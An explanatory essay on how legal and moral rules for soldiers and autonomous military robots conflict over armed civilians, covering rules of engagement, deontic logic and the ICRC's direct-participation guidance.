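# Conflicting legal and moral rules for soldiers and military robots: the case of the armed civilian

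## What are the two orders, and what rules stand behind them?

Soldiers in war act under several sets of rules: international law, the directives of their own government and army, their commander's orders, and their own sense of right and wrong. These usually agree, but they can conflict when a soldier meets an armed civilian, someone who carries a weapon but belongs to no armed force. One order may then require force against that person while another forbids it. Engineers who build military robots face a harder version of this problem because they must decide in advance what the machine will do when both orders seem to apply.

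### The patrol and the five people

Suppose a commander sends a foot patrol into a village during an armed conflict with orders to neutralise armed persons and not to harm civilians. Neutralising a person means stopping them from being a threat, whether by killing, wounding, disarming or detaining them. The patrol may consist only of soldiers, or it may include a ground robot with a camera and a gun, programmed with the same two orders.

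One morning the patrol meets five people. A farmer with a rifle is guarding his livestock outside the village and has not pointed the rifle at anybody. A villager in ordinary clothes is firing at the patrol. An unarmed lookout on a roof is reporting the patrol's position by radio. A medic of the enemy army is carrying a rifle. The fifth is an enemy fighter who has dropped his weapon and raised his hands.

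Read literally, the order to neutralise armed persons covers the farmer, the villager and the medic, but not the lookout, whose radio may well be more dangerous to the patrol than the farmer's rifle. The order not to harm civilians seems to cover the farmer and the lookout, and perhaps the villager, since he wears no uniform and may not belong to an army. Whether either reading is legally correct is a separate question, and the answer differs among the five people.

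### Four layers of rules

The broadest set of rules behind the two orders is the law of armed conflict, the treaties and customs that govern conduct in war, which many lawyers call international humanitarian law. States make it by signing treaties and through long practice that they come to regard as binding, and both governments and individual soldiers must obey it. The central text on protecting civilians is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and is available from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes this body of law. Some states have stayed outside the treaty, including the United States, which signed it but never ratified it. These states are still bound by customary law, which gives the protection of civilians just as much prominence. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an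 article on autonomous weapons, reports that nearly a third of the rules in the ICRC's study of custom involve the duty to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

The rules of engagement come next. These are directives from a state's own military authorities on when, where and how its forces may use force. The official American definition, which the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) reproduces, refers to the "circumstances and limitations" under which US forces will begin or continue combat. The United States classifies its standing rules as secret, and most countries do much the same with the rules for actual operations. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) is a rare public account, by British, Canadian, Australian and American authors who wanted a text that officers from different countries could discuss together. It contains numbered series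 of possible rules on subjects such as warning shots, detention, the identification of targets and crowd control, and planners choose from these and fill in the blanks for each mission. Operations staff usually draft the rules with legal advisers, national authorities approve them, and soldiers on patrol may get a summary on a card.

Rules of engagement therefore combine law with political guidance and tactical considerations, so they differ from army to army. Cole and colleagues mention governments that tolerate less incidental harm to civilians than the law allows, and others whose national law restricts deadly force in defence of property. Two allied patrols in the same village could have different permissions. Cole and colleagues accept such differences. They would rather have allies negotiate over them, and tell each other about any they cannot resolve, than fall back on the lowest common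 denominator.

The specific order differs from rules of engagement, which, according to the Cole account, assign no missions and give no tactical instructions. Operations orders do that. "Neutralise armed persons in the village" is a task that a commander sets on a given day for a given purpose. "Do not harm civilians" comes in the same briefing, but it is in substance a reminder of the law and the rules of engagement, short enough for a tired soldier to remember.

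The remaining layer is morality, which no authority issues. It includes the convictions a soldier brings from home and the professional ethic armies try to teach, such as restraint towards the helpless and loyalty to one's own unit. A soldier may hold his fire because he thinks it wrong to shoot someone the law would let him shoot, but that choice can endanger the rest of his patrol, which is also a moral concern. Moral conviction is not a legal defence, so a soldier who kills a prisoner commits a war crime even if he sincerely believes the man deserves it.

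The law is meant to take precedence over rules of engagement, and rules of engagement over orders. Each level may narrow what the one above allows but may not widen it. Maurizio Moreno, in his foreword to the handbook by Cole and colleagues, writes that legal constraints "may never be exceeded", though rules of engagement often tighten them. Cole and colleagues apply the same principle to governments, whose policy direction cannot authorise force outside the law, and to commanders, who may restrict the rules they receive but cannot authorise their troops to go beyond them. ICRC guidance for military staffs also treats it as a basic rule that no state may cite its domestic law as a reason for failing to carry out its international obligations. The patrol's commander could therefore forbid it to shoot at anyone who has not fired first, even if the rules of engagement allow more, but could not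 order it to kill every man with a rifle if some of those men have legal protection.

Cole and colleagues explain that the rules for a mission generally do not limit the right of soldiers and units to defend themselves against an actual or imminent attack, although some countries let commanders restrict this right. Under this general rule, a patrol under fire from the villager does not need authority from the order about armed persons to respond. Under the handbook's restrictive approach, commanders must assume they have no authority for any other measure unless a rule covers it.

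The scheme is also less clear in practice. Carswell, in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, finds that treaties and custom do not translate easily into coherent rules of engagement, and he thinks that differences of language between armies and humanitarian organisations make this worse. One dispute he examines is where the conduct of hostilities ends and law enforcement begins. This matters to the farmer because, if his rifle breaks a local weapons ban, he may be a case for the police, who work under much tighter limits on lethal force than soldiers fighting an enemy. Commanders who find their rules unclear are supposed to ask higher authority at once. That is sensible for a headquarters, but it is of limited help to a soldier who has a few seconds to decide.

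### The terms that the law uses

The basic division in the law of armed conflict is between combatants and civilians, and "armed person" is not a separate category. Under Article 43 of the Protocol, combatants are the members of the armed forces of a party to the conflict, except for medical personnel and chaplains. They have a right to take a direct part in the fighting, so an enemy who captures them must treat them as prisoners of war and may not put them on trial merely for having fought. In return, the enemy may attack them. The term "combatant" is used for wars between states. For civil wars and wars against armed groups, Cole and colleagues use "fighters" instead.

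Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces, certain militias, or a group of inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader. The definition does not depend on whether a person has a weapon, so an armed person can be a civilian. If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, soldiers must treat that person as one. Article 51 protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Lawyers call such conduct direct participation in hostilities, and they have argued at length over what it includes and when it stops.

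Three duties govern what soldiers may do with these categories. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians as such. The Protocol imposes it at all times. A counterpart rule forbids soldiers to attack anyone whom they recognise, or in the circumstances should recognise, to be hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. Because the rule also covers people whose condition he should have recognised, a soldier cannot excuse himself by failing to look.

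Precautions are the steps an attacker must take before an attack. As *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* sets out, Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, and they must choose weapons and methods that minimize incidental harm. For the patrol, this could mean watching the man on the slope through a scope for another minute, or calling out to him. How much is feasible depends on the attacker's position. The paper contrasts infantry clearing a trench, who can look at a wounded enemy and hear him scream, with a helicopter crew overhead. The crew can do neither, so the law requires less of them. By that reasoning, it requires a lot of a foot patrol.

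Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Suppose a family is sheltering in the house from which the villager is shooting. A grenade through the window might stop him, but the soldiers would have to weigh the family's lives against the advantage of stopping him. In self-defence, proportionality means instead that the force used should not exceed, in nature, duration or scope, what is needed to end the threat. Cole and colleagues warn against confusing the two meanings.

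Neither of the patrol's orders matches these definitions exactly. "Do not harm civilians" is stricter than the law. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, soldiers may lawfully carry out an attack they know will harm civilians, as long as the target is military, they have reduced the harm as far as they can, and the harm is proportionate. A commander may ask for more restraint than that. "Neutralise armed persons" is broader than the law, because carrying a weapon does not settle whether someone is a lawful target. Since no order can widen what the law allows, the patrol has to understand it as an order to neutralise only those armed persons against whom it may lawfully use force, by means that are lawful in each case. The soldier still has to work out who those persons are. On the Cole account, permission to use deadly force includes permission for every lesser degree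 of force that the law allows, so disarming or detaining a man can satisfy the order as well as shooting him.

### From soldiers to machines

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This is nearly the wording of the US Defense Department's directive, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026). Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complain that the definition is too broad for most purposes because it covers landmines and, on a strict reading, even human soldiers. They also report that a UN group of government experts agreed in 2026 on a similar definition for lethal systems. An earlier UN draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), clarifies that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator has set the parameters of the target. This matters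 for the patrol because a commander who programs a robot to engage anyone carrying a rifle in the village has set the parameters, but the robot still picks the person. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats this capacity to select as the core of the definition.

The question of the two orders began to pass from soldiers to machines in the 2000s. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), an early landmark sponsored by the US Office of Naval Research, appeared after the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, where bomb disposal was a large part of their work. Most if not all of the robots in use were semi-autonomous at best, and Lin, Bekey and Abney thought that autonomous battlefield robots might be years away. Their proposed goal was a machine that would break the laws of war and the rules of engagement less often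 than soldiers do, though they suspected that programming it would be harder than it sounds. A few weapons already met today's definition of an autonomous weapon. Most navies have long had guns that intercept incoming missiles on their own, and some missiles home on radar signals, though recognising a radar signal is far easier than telling a farmer from a fighter. More recently, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, increasingly autonomous systems have been used broadly and in many roles in the war between Russia and Ukraine. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International's Carolyn Horn, who was campaigning for a treaty, spoke of growing reports that armed forces are testing and deploying autonomous weapons. Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding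 treaty mandate* (2026) that states meeting in Geneva that November gave themselves two years to develop an international instrument and left open whether it will be binding. The ICRC wants a binding one that prohibits autonomous systems from directly targeting people. Under such a treaty, a robot on the patrol could not lawfully choose to fire at any of the five.

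## How do rules that look consistent come into conflict?

The orders to neutralise armed persons and not to harm civilians do not contradict each other, because a patrol could obey both in a village where no civilian is armed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, the philosopher Ruth Marcus called rules consistent if there are possible circumstances in which no conflict between them will emerge. The two orders are consistent in this sense, but they still conflict when a soldier meets the armed farmer. The encyclopedia gives the example of criminal defence lawyers, who must keep their clients' secrets and must also tell the court when a client commits perjury. These duties would never conflict if no client committed perjury, but lawyers cannot count on that.

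### From two orders to a contradiction

The argument requires four premises: the patrol ought to neutralise all armed persons, it may not harm any civilian, neutralising a person harms that person, and the farmer is both armed and a civilian.

The patrol ought to neutralise the farmer because he is armed. But he is also a civilian, whom it ought not to harm, and it cannot neutralise him without harming him. The patrol therefore ought to neutralise him and also ought not to neutralise him. The other three premises do not produce this conflict without the farmer.

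Logicians can write such conflicts out in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. The roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who designed software meant to keep military robots within the law, discussed deontic logic in an interview with Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*. He liked its transparency because a system built on it, unlike a neural network, can explain its reasoning to a person.

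In the table below, O means "it ought to be that", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", ∀x means "for every person x", and □ means "necessarily". A(x) stands for "x is armed", C(x) for "x is a civilian", N(x) for "the patrol neutralises x", H(x) for "the patrol harms x", and f for the farmer.

| Step | Formula | In words | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀x (A(x) → O N(x)) | The patrol ought to neutralise every armed person | Premise (an order) |
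| 2 | ∀x (C(x) → O ¬H(x)) | The patrol ought not to harm any civilian | Premise (an order) |
| 3 | □ ∀x (N(x) → H(x)) | Neutralising a person harms that person | Premise |
| 4 | A(f) ∧ C(f) | The farmer is armed and a civilian | Premise (a fact) |
| 5 | O N(f) | The patrol ought to neutralise the farmer | 1 and 4 |
| 6 | O ¬H(f) | The patrol ought not to harm the farmer | 2 and 4 |
| 7 | □ (¬H(f) → ¬N(f)) | Not harming the farmer requires not neutralising him | 3 |
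| 8 | O ¬N(f) | The patrol ought not to neutralise the farmer | 6 and 7 |
| 9 | O N(f) ∧ O ¬N(f) | The patrol ought to neutralise him and ought not to | 5 and 8 |

Step 8 depends on the principle that whatever an obligatory act necessarily involves is also obligatory: □(p → q) → (Op → Oq). Step 9 states two obligations that nobody can fulfil together, which is not strictly a contradiction. To contradict "the patrol ought to neutralise him", one would have to say that it has no such obligation. Standard deontic logic, the traditional textbook system, makes the two obligations contradictory with an axiom called No Conflicts, Op → ¬O¬p, which means that if something is obligatory, its opposite is not. Applied to step 5, the axiom gives ¬O¬N(f), the negation of step 8.

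The system has this axiom because of how it defines obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains that something is obligatory if it holds in every acceptable world, where a world is a complete way things might go. The system also assumes that at least one world is always acceptable. If both obligations held, the patrol would have to neutralise the farmer and not neutralise him in that same world, which is impossible.

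In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a robot that reasoned strictly in this way could also derive an obligation to shoot the lookout, or the whole village. Deleting the No Conflicts axiom would not prevent this, because the rest of the system combines two obligations into a single obligation to do both. When doing both is impossible, the system makes everything else obligatory too.

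Suppose programmers give the robot the two orders, the premise about harm and No Conflicts, but tell it nothing about the farmer. The robot can then prove that there are no armed civilians without looking at the village, because the existence of even one would lead to a contradiction.

Another argument reaches a contradiction without step 8 by assuming that someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Steps 5 and 6 then combine into O(N(f) ∧ ¬H(f)), so the patrol must be able to neutralise the farmer without harming him, which step 3 rules out. Philosophers who believe in genuine moral dilemmas therefore have to reject at least one principle in each argument. Most of the debate has been about the argument without step 8, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the principles behind the table as harder to deny.

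Many logicians concluded that the logic was at fault. A survey chapter also called *Deontic Logic* points out that the earliest systems excluded conflicts between norms, and that the field no longer treats the "standard" system as its standard. A logic that allows conflicts can record both obligations without deriving nonsense from them, but it does not tell the patrol which one to obey. The usual remedies are to rank the orders or add exceptions to them, and both have difficulties of their own.

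### When neutralising does no harm

The premise about harm is the weakest of the four. Soldiers can neutralise the farmer by taking his rifle away. If he hands it over, N(f) is true and H(f) is false, so Step 7 fails and the patrol has obeyed both orders. The commander probably meant bodily injury by "harm", though on a broader reading disarming the farmer could still harm him, because he could lose his livestock. A more practical problem is that disarming him puts the soldiers at greater risk, since somebody has to walk up to an armed man.

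The patrol's robot cannot grab a rifle. It might broadcast a demand that the farmer drop his weapon, but if he does not understand or does not comply, its only remaining way to neutralise him is to shoot. The premise about harm is then true for the robot but false for the soldiers beside it, so the same two orders can conflict for one member of the patrol but not for another. An engineer cannot discover this from the wording of the orders alone.

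The premise holds for both the soldiers and the robot when the villager is firing from a house, because none of them can disarm him from across the street. The legal rule on direct participation in hostilities resolves the conflict in his case.

### From "armed" to "hostile"

The conflict over the farmer comes from two overlapping categories. Conflicts also arise when soldiers rely on visible signs of hostility, when rules of engagement are stricter or looser than the law, when two bodies of law apply to the same act, when a person's status changes within minutes, and when an act is morally required but not legally required.

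Overlap was a constant problem in the American wars after 2001, where much of the enemy wore no uniform. The legal scholars Blank and Guiora (2010) found "a disturbing lack of clarity" about who the enemy was in three conflicts then under way: the NATO campaign in Afghanistan, the US campaign in Iraq, and US drone strikes against the Taliban and al-Qaeda in Pakistan.

Soldiers in that position cannot see hostility at a distance, so they look for visible signs, such as a rifle and a person's sex and approximate age. Type Investigations' *Lethal Profiling Afghan Men* (2013) examined investigative documents about an American attack in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province and concluded that US personnel killed civilians there because they believed that any military-age male carrying a weapon should count as a combatant. A handbook from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned suggests that the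 problem was wider. It warned that a number of incidents had shown the danger of "leading language", such as the abbreviation MAM (military-age male), which implies that the people described belong to armed forces and are legitimate targets.

Anyone who assumes that an armed man cannot be a civilian makes the same kind of mistake as the robot that proves armed civilians do not exist. He will never notice that the two orders conflict, because he has ruled out the case in which they do. The assumption makes a hard decision easy, which may be part of its appeal to people under pressure.

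Being armed is also an unreliable sign of hostility, because a farmer or medic may carry a weapon without being hostile, and a lookout for the enemy may be unarmed. Adding age and sex as criteria does not help, because most of the men in any village would meet them.

Political labels, like visible signs, can be used to justify force. *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025), a Military.com article, discusses governments that justify force by calling people terrorists, criminals or "narco-terrorists". It argues that these labels have no legal effect because a decision to attack must rest on objective facts about a person's function and what he is doing at the time.

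### Status-based and conduct-based rules of engagement

Armies use two main kinds of rules to tell soldiers whom they may attack, and neither depends on whether a person is armed. Status-based rules permit soldiers to attack anyone who belongs to an enemy force, while conduct-based rules permit them to attack a person because of what he or she is doing. American forces in Iraq carried cards with both kinds of rules within a few years of each other.

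The US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) cites the 101st Airborne Division's card for the 2003 invasion. The card was status-based, directing soldiers to fire at all members of forces that the proper authority had declared hostile. In one of its examples, an unarmed enemy soldier sees the American and only stares. The prescribed response is to shoot him, because he belongs to a hostile force and is therefore a lawful target. The manual also quotes an authority who says that a combatant may be attacked regardless of his duties or how near he is to the fighting.

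By 2007 the invasion had become a counterinsurgency, and the card given to more than 150,000 coalition troops was conduct-based. It allowed soldiers to engage people who were committing hostile acts against coalition forces or showing hostile intent towards them, which means, roughly, threatening to use force imminently. It did not mention targets based on status. John Cherry and Michael Rizzotti, two American officers, reproduce the card in the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021).

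The two cards give different results for the five people on the patrol's route. Under the 2003 card, the farmer is not a target because he belongs to no hostile force. But a soldier who read it literally would shoot both the medic and the fighter with his hands up, since both belong to the enemy army. He needs the rest of the law to know that he must not. Under the 2007 card, the villager is a target, and the farmer is not one unless he does something threatening. Whether the lookout is a target depends on whether reporting a patrol's position is a hostile act. "Neutralise armed persons" fits neither card, because a person can have a rifle without belonging to a force or attacking anyone.

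Cherry and Rizzotti think the 2007 card misled soldiers about the law. They accept that a commander may limit the use of force for reasons of policy. But the card was written in the language of self-defence, and in their experience soldiers came to believe that they may lawfully shoot only to defend themselves. They give the example of a man who has exchanged fire with the patrol and just left the scene. Self-defence would no longer justify shooting him, but on their reading of the law he remains a lawful target for at least as long as he is leaving, and possibly for longer if he is likely to attack again.

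Cherry and Rizzotti also discuss a car speeding towards a checkpoint. Some participants at a conference of military lawyers had treated this as a case of self-defence, but Cherry and Rizzotti would treat the driver as a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities. The soldiers would shoot under either description, but the choice matters once the danger has passed and when someone has to write the rule for a machine.

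Other observers of the same wars worried that soldiers fired when they should not have. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) examined how US troops judged hostile intent and linked misjudgements to civilian deaths that were probably avoidable. Gaston (2017), in *When Looks Could Kill*, calls Afghanistan a "petri dish" for these concepts and finds that the states fighting there applied them differently. The two complaints are compatible because a conduct-based rule can protect an enemy fighter who is doing nothing hostile at the moment and fail to protect a farmer who makes a sudden movement.

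Commanders in Afghanistan deliberately tightened the rules of engagement. Geiß and Siegrist explain in *Has the armed conflict in Afghanistan affected the rules on the conduct of hostilities?* that a permissive approach to civilian harm had worked against the campaign's long-term strategic goals, and that the rules became in some respects more restrictive than the law. In a 2011 directive quoted by Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, General John Allen reminded soldiers that "every civilian casualty is a detriment to our interests".

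Evidence of rules looser than the law is harder to find because governments do not publicize them. On 5 May 2019, US forces carried out daytime bombings of buildings with people inside in the Afghan district of Bakwa. The UN mission in Afghanistan said it had never before received allegations of civilian casualties on such a scale from that type of operation. Its report, which the ICRC includes in its casebook, saw a "worrying shift" in American targeting policy and practice. The mission suspected a change in the rules based on the results of the bombing.

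If either the law or the rules of engagement permits a shot that the other forbids, the two do not conflict, because the soldier can comply with both by holding fire. A conflict begins when somebody turns a permission into a duty, as the patrol's commander did when he ordered his soldiers to neutralise armed persons. A soldier who then meets an armed man whom the rules of engagement protect must disobey either the order or the rules, unless he can find a harmless way to neutralise him.

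### When the law or the person changes

Two bodies of international law can apply to the same killing and differ on whether it is lawful. The law of armed conflict lets soldiers attack an enemy fighter because of his status, even if he is asleep. Under human rights law, which also governs policing, the use of force depends on what the person is doing, and lethal force is generally allowed only when it is necessary to protect life. A patrol in an occupied city may have to apply both on the same afternoon. According to the Lieber Institute article, if criminals with no connection to the war attack the patrol, its right to shoot back comes from human rights law and the law on keeping order, and the rules for fighting an enemy do not apply.

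The American drone strikes in Pakistan raised the problem more sharply, because many of the targets were far from any battlefield. Under the law of armed conflict, the United States could kill a suspected fighter in his own home, whereas under human rights law the authorities would have had to try to arrest him first. Goodman examines how to reconcile the two bodies of law for suspected members of armed groups, both in places such as Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria and beyond any recognisable battlefield. For the patrol, this means that the same order can be lawful in one village and unlawful in the next if the fighting has not reached it.

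A person's status can also change faster than an order can. The fifth man on the patrol's route was a lawful target until he dropped his weapon and raised his hands, and he would become one again if he picked it up. At sea, a torpedo can turn enemy sailors whom a submarine may attack into shipwrecked people in the water. Lin and colleagues recount that sailors had long recognised a moral duty to rescue survivors. In the Second World War, German submarines had little room for survivors and risked detection and attack when they surfaced. In 1942 the German navy issued the Laconia Order, which released its submarines from the duty on grounds of military necessity, and other navies soon followed. A captain who stopped to pick up survivors after that was following his conscience against his orders and possibly endangering his own crew.

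### Schieman's three difficulties

Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, thinks people underestimate how hard it is to follow the law of war because they do it without noticing the skill involved. In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), he identifies three difficulties that any agent has to overcome, and he doubts that a machine could overcome them by training on examples of lawful conduct.

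One difficulty is that rules come in many kinds. Some are so concrete that anyone who understands them knows how to apply them, as with a single instruction in a computer program. Others, such as "treat people with respect", are so abstract that they cover countless situations without describing any. Laws mostly fall between these extremes, so in Schieman's view they are neither as simple as computer commands nor as few as moral principles. Rules also differ in whether they require, permit or forbid. The patrol has to combine a ban on shooting a man who has surrendered, which is fairly concrete, with a duty of constant care for civilians, which is not concrete at all.

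Vague words are another difficulty. Schieman cites a provision of Additional Protocol I that requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. The rule's strictness depends almost entirely on what "reasonable" means, which may differ from one community to another. Ordinary prohibitions are no clearer. When Schieman tells his son not to hit people, he means something like "never hit a person unless they are physically harming you", and he finds the exceptions hard to state in full. "Do not harm civilians" likewise leaves its exceptions unstated. Lin and colleagues find the rule to minimise incidental damage similarly vague. They ask whether it allows an attack that kills one high-ranking combatant and five civilians, and note that a robot may need an exact number, which the rule does not give.

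The remaining difficulty, which Schieman calls global reasoning, is that nobody can apply these rules one at a time. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination, but a reader would be unlikely to guess that from the sentence alone. The reader would need other texts, such as a 1956 US Army field manual, and would also have to know that interpretations change over time.

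Schieman's main example concerns vehicles carrying wounded fighters. Under the First Geneva Convention of 1949, the red cross and red crescent mark medical personnel and vehicles as protected. In counterinsurgency campaigns, he writes, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even ones that appeared to be used for life-saving care. He regards this as legally justifiable because the vehicles carried no emblem. Yet the emblem is meant to help the wounded, and that purpose applies just as much to a farmer's pickup carrying a bleeding man. The permission also had a military reason, since fighters often used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence after a battle.

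His legal conclusion is open to dispute. A badly wounded fighter is hors de combat, and so protected, whether or not the vehicle carrying him displays a red cross. If the soldiers can see the wounded man, the permission on their card may conflict with the law as well as with morality. If they can see only a pickup driving away from a firefight, it may be a lawful target or an improvised ambulance. They need to work out which rule governs the shot before the vehicle is out of range, considering together the emblem, the protection of the wounded, the card and the likely purpose of the journey.

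## When may an armed civilian lawfully be attacked?

Soldiers may attack an armed civilian only while he is taking a direct part in hostilities. A rifle can be evidence that he is doing so, but many people in a war zone carry one for other reasons.

### Why a weapon does not settle the question

The farmer is a civilian under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I even though he carries a rifle. Carrying weapons openly matters for one exception, the levée en masse. Inhabitants of unoccupied territory who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader no longer count as civilians if they carry those arms openly and respect the laws of war. This exception does not cover the farmer, because he is guarding animals, not resisting an invasion. Under Article 51(3), a civilian loses protection from attack while directly participating in hostilities. This rule concerns conduct and does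 not mention weapons.

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, an authoritative text, seems to conflict with this. It suggests that "hostilities" include the time when a civilian is carrying a weapon as well as when he is using it. Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, quotes this passage but insists that only specific hostile acts count. The two positions are consistent if the commentary means people such as a man carrying a rifle to an ambush. If it meant everyone carrying a rifle, the farmer would lose his protection from attack even when he carried one only to mind his livestock.

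Customary law contains the same rules. In the ICRC's study of customary law, Rule 5 defines civilians, and under Rule 6 they lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia affirmed in 2004 that this loss of protection is customary law. Every Casualty's *Victim status*, a guide to who counts as a civilian victim, also cites Rule 25 on medical personnel and Rule 47 on people who are hors de combat. The ICRC's *Civilian person* defines civilians in wars against armed groups as everyone who belongs to neither the state's forces nor the organised groups.

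Under Article 41 of the Protocol, a man who is hors de combat keeps his protection only if he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Article 57 requires attackers to verify their target beforehand and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. The soldiers on patrol therefore have to keep watching a man after they have opened fire on him.

### The three tests of direct participation

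The treaties do not define direct participation. To clarify the term, the ICRC and the TMC Asser Institute in The Hague held five meetings from 2003 to 2008, each with 40 to 50 legal experts from armies, governments, universities and non-governmental organisations. Nils Melzer, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, wrote the resulting guidance. It is not legally binding, and the ICRC took sole responsibility for it because the experts disagreed on several points. Under the guidance, a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only if a specific act of his meets three criteria: threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus.

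To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects from attack. Military harm can be slight and need not involve violence. Melzer gives the examples of clearing the enemy's mines, tapping the telephones of its high command and passing on tactical information for an attack. The harm only has to be likely, so a sniper who misses still meets the threshold. A civilian who refuses to act as an informer does not, because failing to help an army is different from harming it.

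Direct causation means the act must cause the harm in one step. This excludes most of the work that sustains an army. Munitions workers and food suppliers may be indispensable, but they only build up the army's capacity to do harm. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front would almost certainly be taking a direct part, while one who drives it from a factory to a port would not. The truck is a lawful target even on the way to the port, but an attacker must then count the driver's probable death as incidental harm to a civilian.

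Modern operations divide the work among many people, so Melzer also includes acts that cause harm only as an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation. Someone who marks the target for a drone strike participates directly even though somebody else fires the missile. The experts disagreed about people who build roadside bombs. Melzer regards assembling a bomb in a workshop as too remote to count as direct participation, unlike planting and detonating it.

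Belligerent nexus means that the act must be designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. Villagers who block a road so that insurgents can escape meet this requirement, but refugees who clog the same road do not, even though they may delay an army, because they are not trying to help its enemy. The test is the outwardly apparent purpose of the act, and participants' private motives generally do not matter. Children and people acting under threats can therefore lose their protection from attack, but a driver who does not know that there is a bomb in his van keeps his protection.

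Self-defence against unlawful violence also lacks a belligerent nexus. If soldiers come to loot, rape or murder, civilians may use necessary and proportionate force against them without becoming lawful targets. Melzer points out that the opposite rule would be absurd, because resisting an unlawful attack would make the attack lawful.

The United States uses a looser method. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's guidance with the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*. The manual lists considerations to weigh, such as the military importance of an act and its connection with the fighting, but does not require every act to pass three separate tests. This leaves more room for argument over people like the bomb-maker, and probably more room to attack them.

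### "For such time" and the revolving door

A civilian's direct participation can begin before the first shot and continue after the last one. Melzer includes preparations for a specific hostile act, such as loading bombs onto an aircraft the day before a raid, but not buying or hiding weapons for some unspecified future use. He also includes the journey to the place of the attack and the journey back, until the person has physically separated himself from the operation, for instance by hiding his weapon and resuming other activities.

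He then regains his protection, and he can lose and regain it any number of times. Lawyers call this the revolving door. Suppose the villager fires at the patrol in the morning, puts his rifle under the floor, and is mending a wall when the soldiers return in the afternoon. On the ICRC's view, they may arrest him for what he did but may not attack him. Melzer regards the revolving door as "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law. He argues that soldiers cannot reliably tell which civilians have fought repeatedly and intend to do so again, so they would kill people by mistake if the law let them attack on that basis.

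The revolving door would give organised armed groups a large advantage, because their members could fight at night and be protected by day, while government soldiers could always be attacked. Melzer therefore treats the armed wing of such a group as its armed forces. Its members are people with a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts. They are not civilians, and soldiers may attack them at any time until they give up the role. Someone the group has recruited, trained and equipped to fight can qualify before his first attack. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also take a direct part in the fighting.

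Military lawyers have objected that this treats the two sides unequally. A cook in a regular army is a lawful target because he is a member, but a man who only cooks for insurgents remains a civilian. Defenders of the rule reply that a regular army has uniforms and formal enlistment to show who belongs, whereas an insurgent group often has neither. If membership depended on looser ties, soldiers might treat a fighter's relatives as members.

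Sources also disagree about civilians who fight repeatedly. In a 2006 case about targeted killings, Israel's High Court of Justice classified members of independent Palestinian armed groups as civilians. But it held that a person who has made a terrorist organisation his "home" and carries out a chain of attacks loses his protection for the whole chain. The court regarded the rests between attacks as preparation for the next one. The American manual also rejects the idea that such a person regains protection between attacks, and Cherry and Rizzotti leave open the possibility of attacking a man after he has left the scene if he is likely to strike again. Some of the ICRC's experts feared instead that even letting soldiers attack a civilian on his way home would invite arbitrary killing.

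This dispute matters less to a patrol than to the planners of a raid. According to the expert discussions Melzer reports, troops reacting to an attack often have to judge people by their visible actions, so they usually respond only while the hostile acts last. An army with solid intelligence about someone's role in a group can plan to attack him when he is doing nothing hostile. The farmer's possible membership would matter only if the soldiers who meet him had such intelligence.

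### The rule for cases of doubt

Melzer applies the Protocol's presumption of civilian status to conduct as well, so soldiers who know a man is a civilian but doubt whether he is taking a direct part in hostilities must assume he is not. They need as much certainty as they can reasonably achieve, given their intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do to themselves or to protected people, but not the certainty a criminal court would require. A patrol that can watch the farmer for ten minutes from behind a wall therefore has less excuse for an error than one that turns a corner and finds him a few metres away.

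The United States long denied that customary law contains such a presumption. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, part of a series from the Lieber Institute at West Point, notes that the 2015 edition of the manual rejected it and let commanders act on the information available to them. Another post in the series reports that the Defense Department was concerned that a presumption would probably increase the danger to civilians and weaken respect for the law, because defenders might exploit it by keeping fighters and military equipment among civilians.

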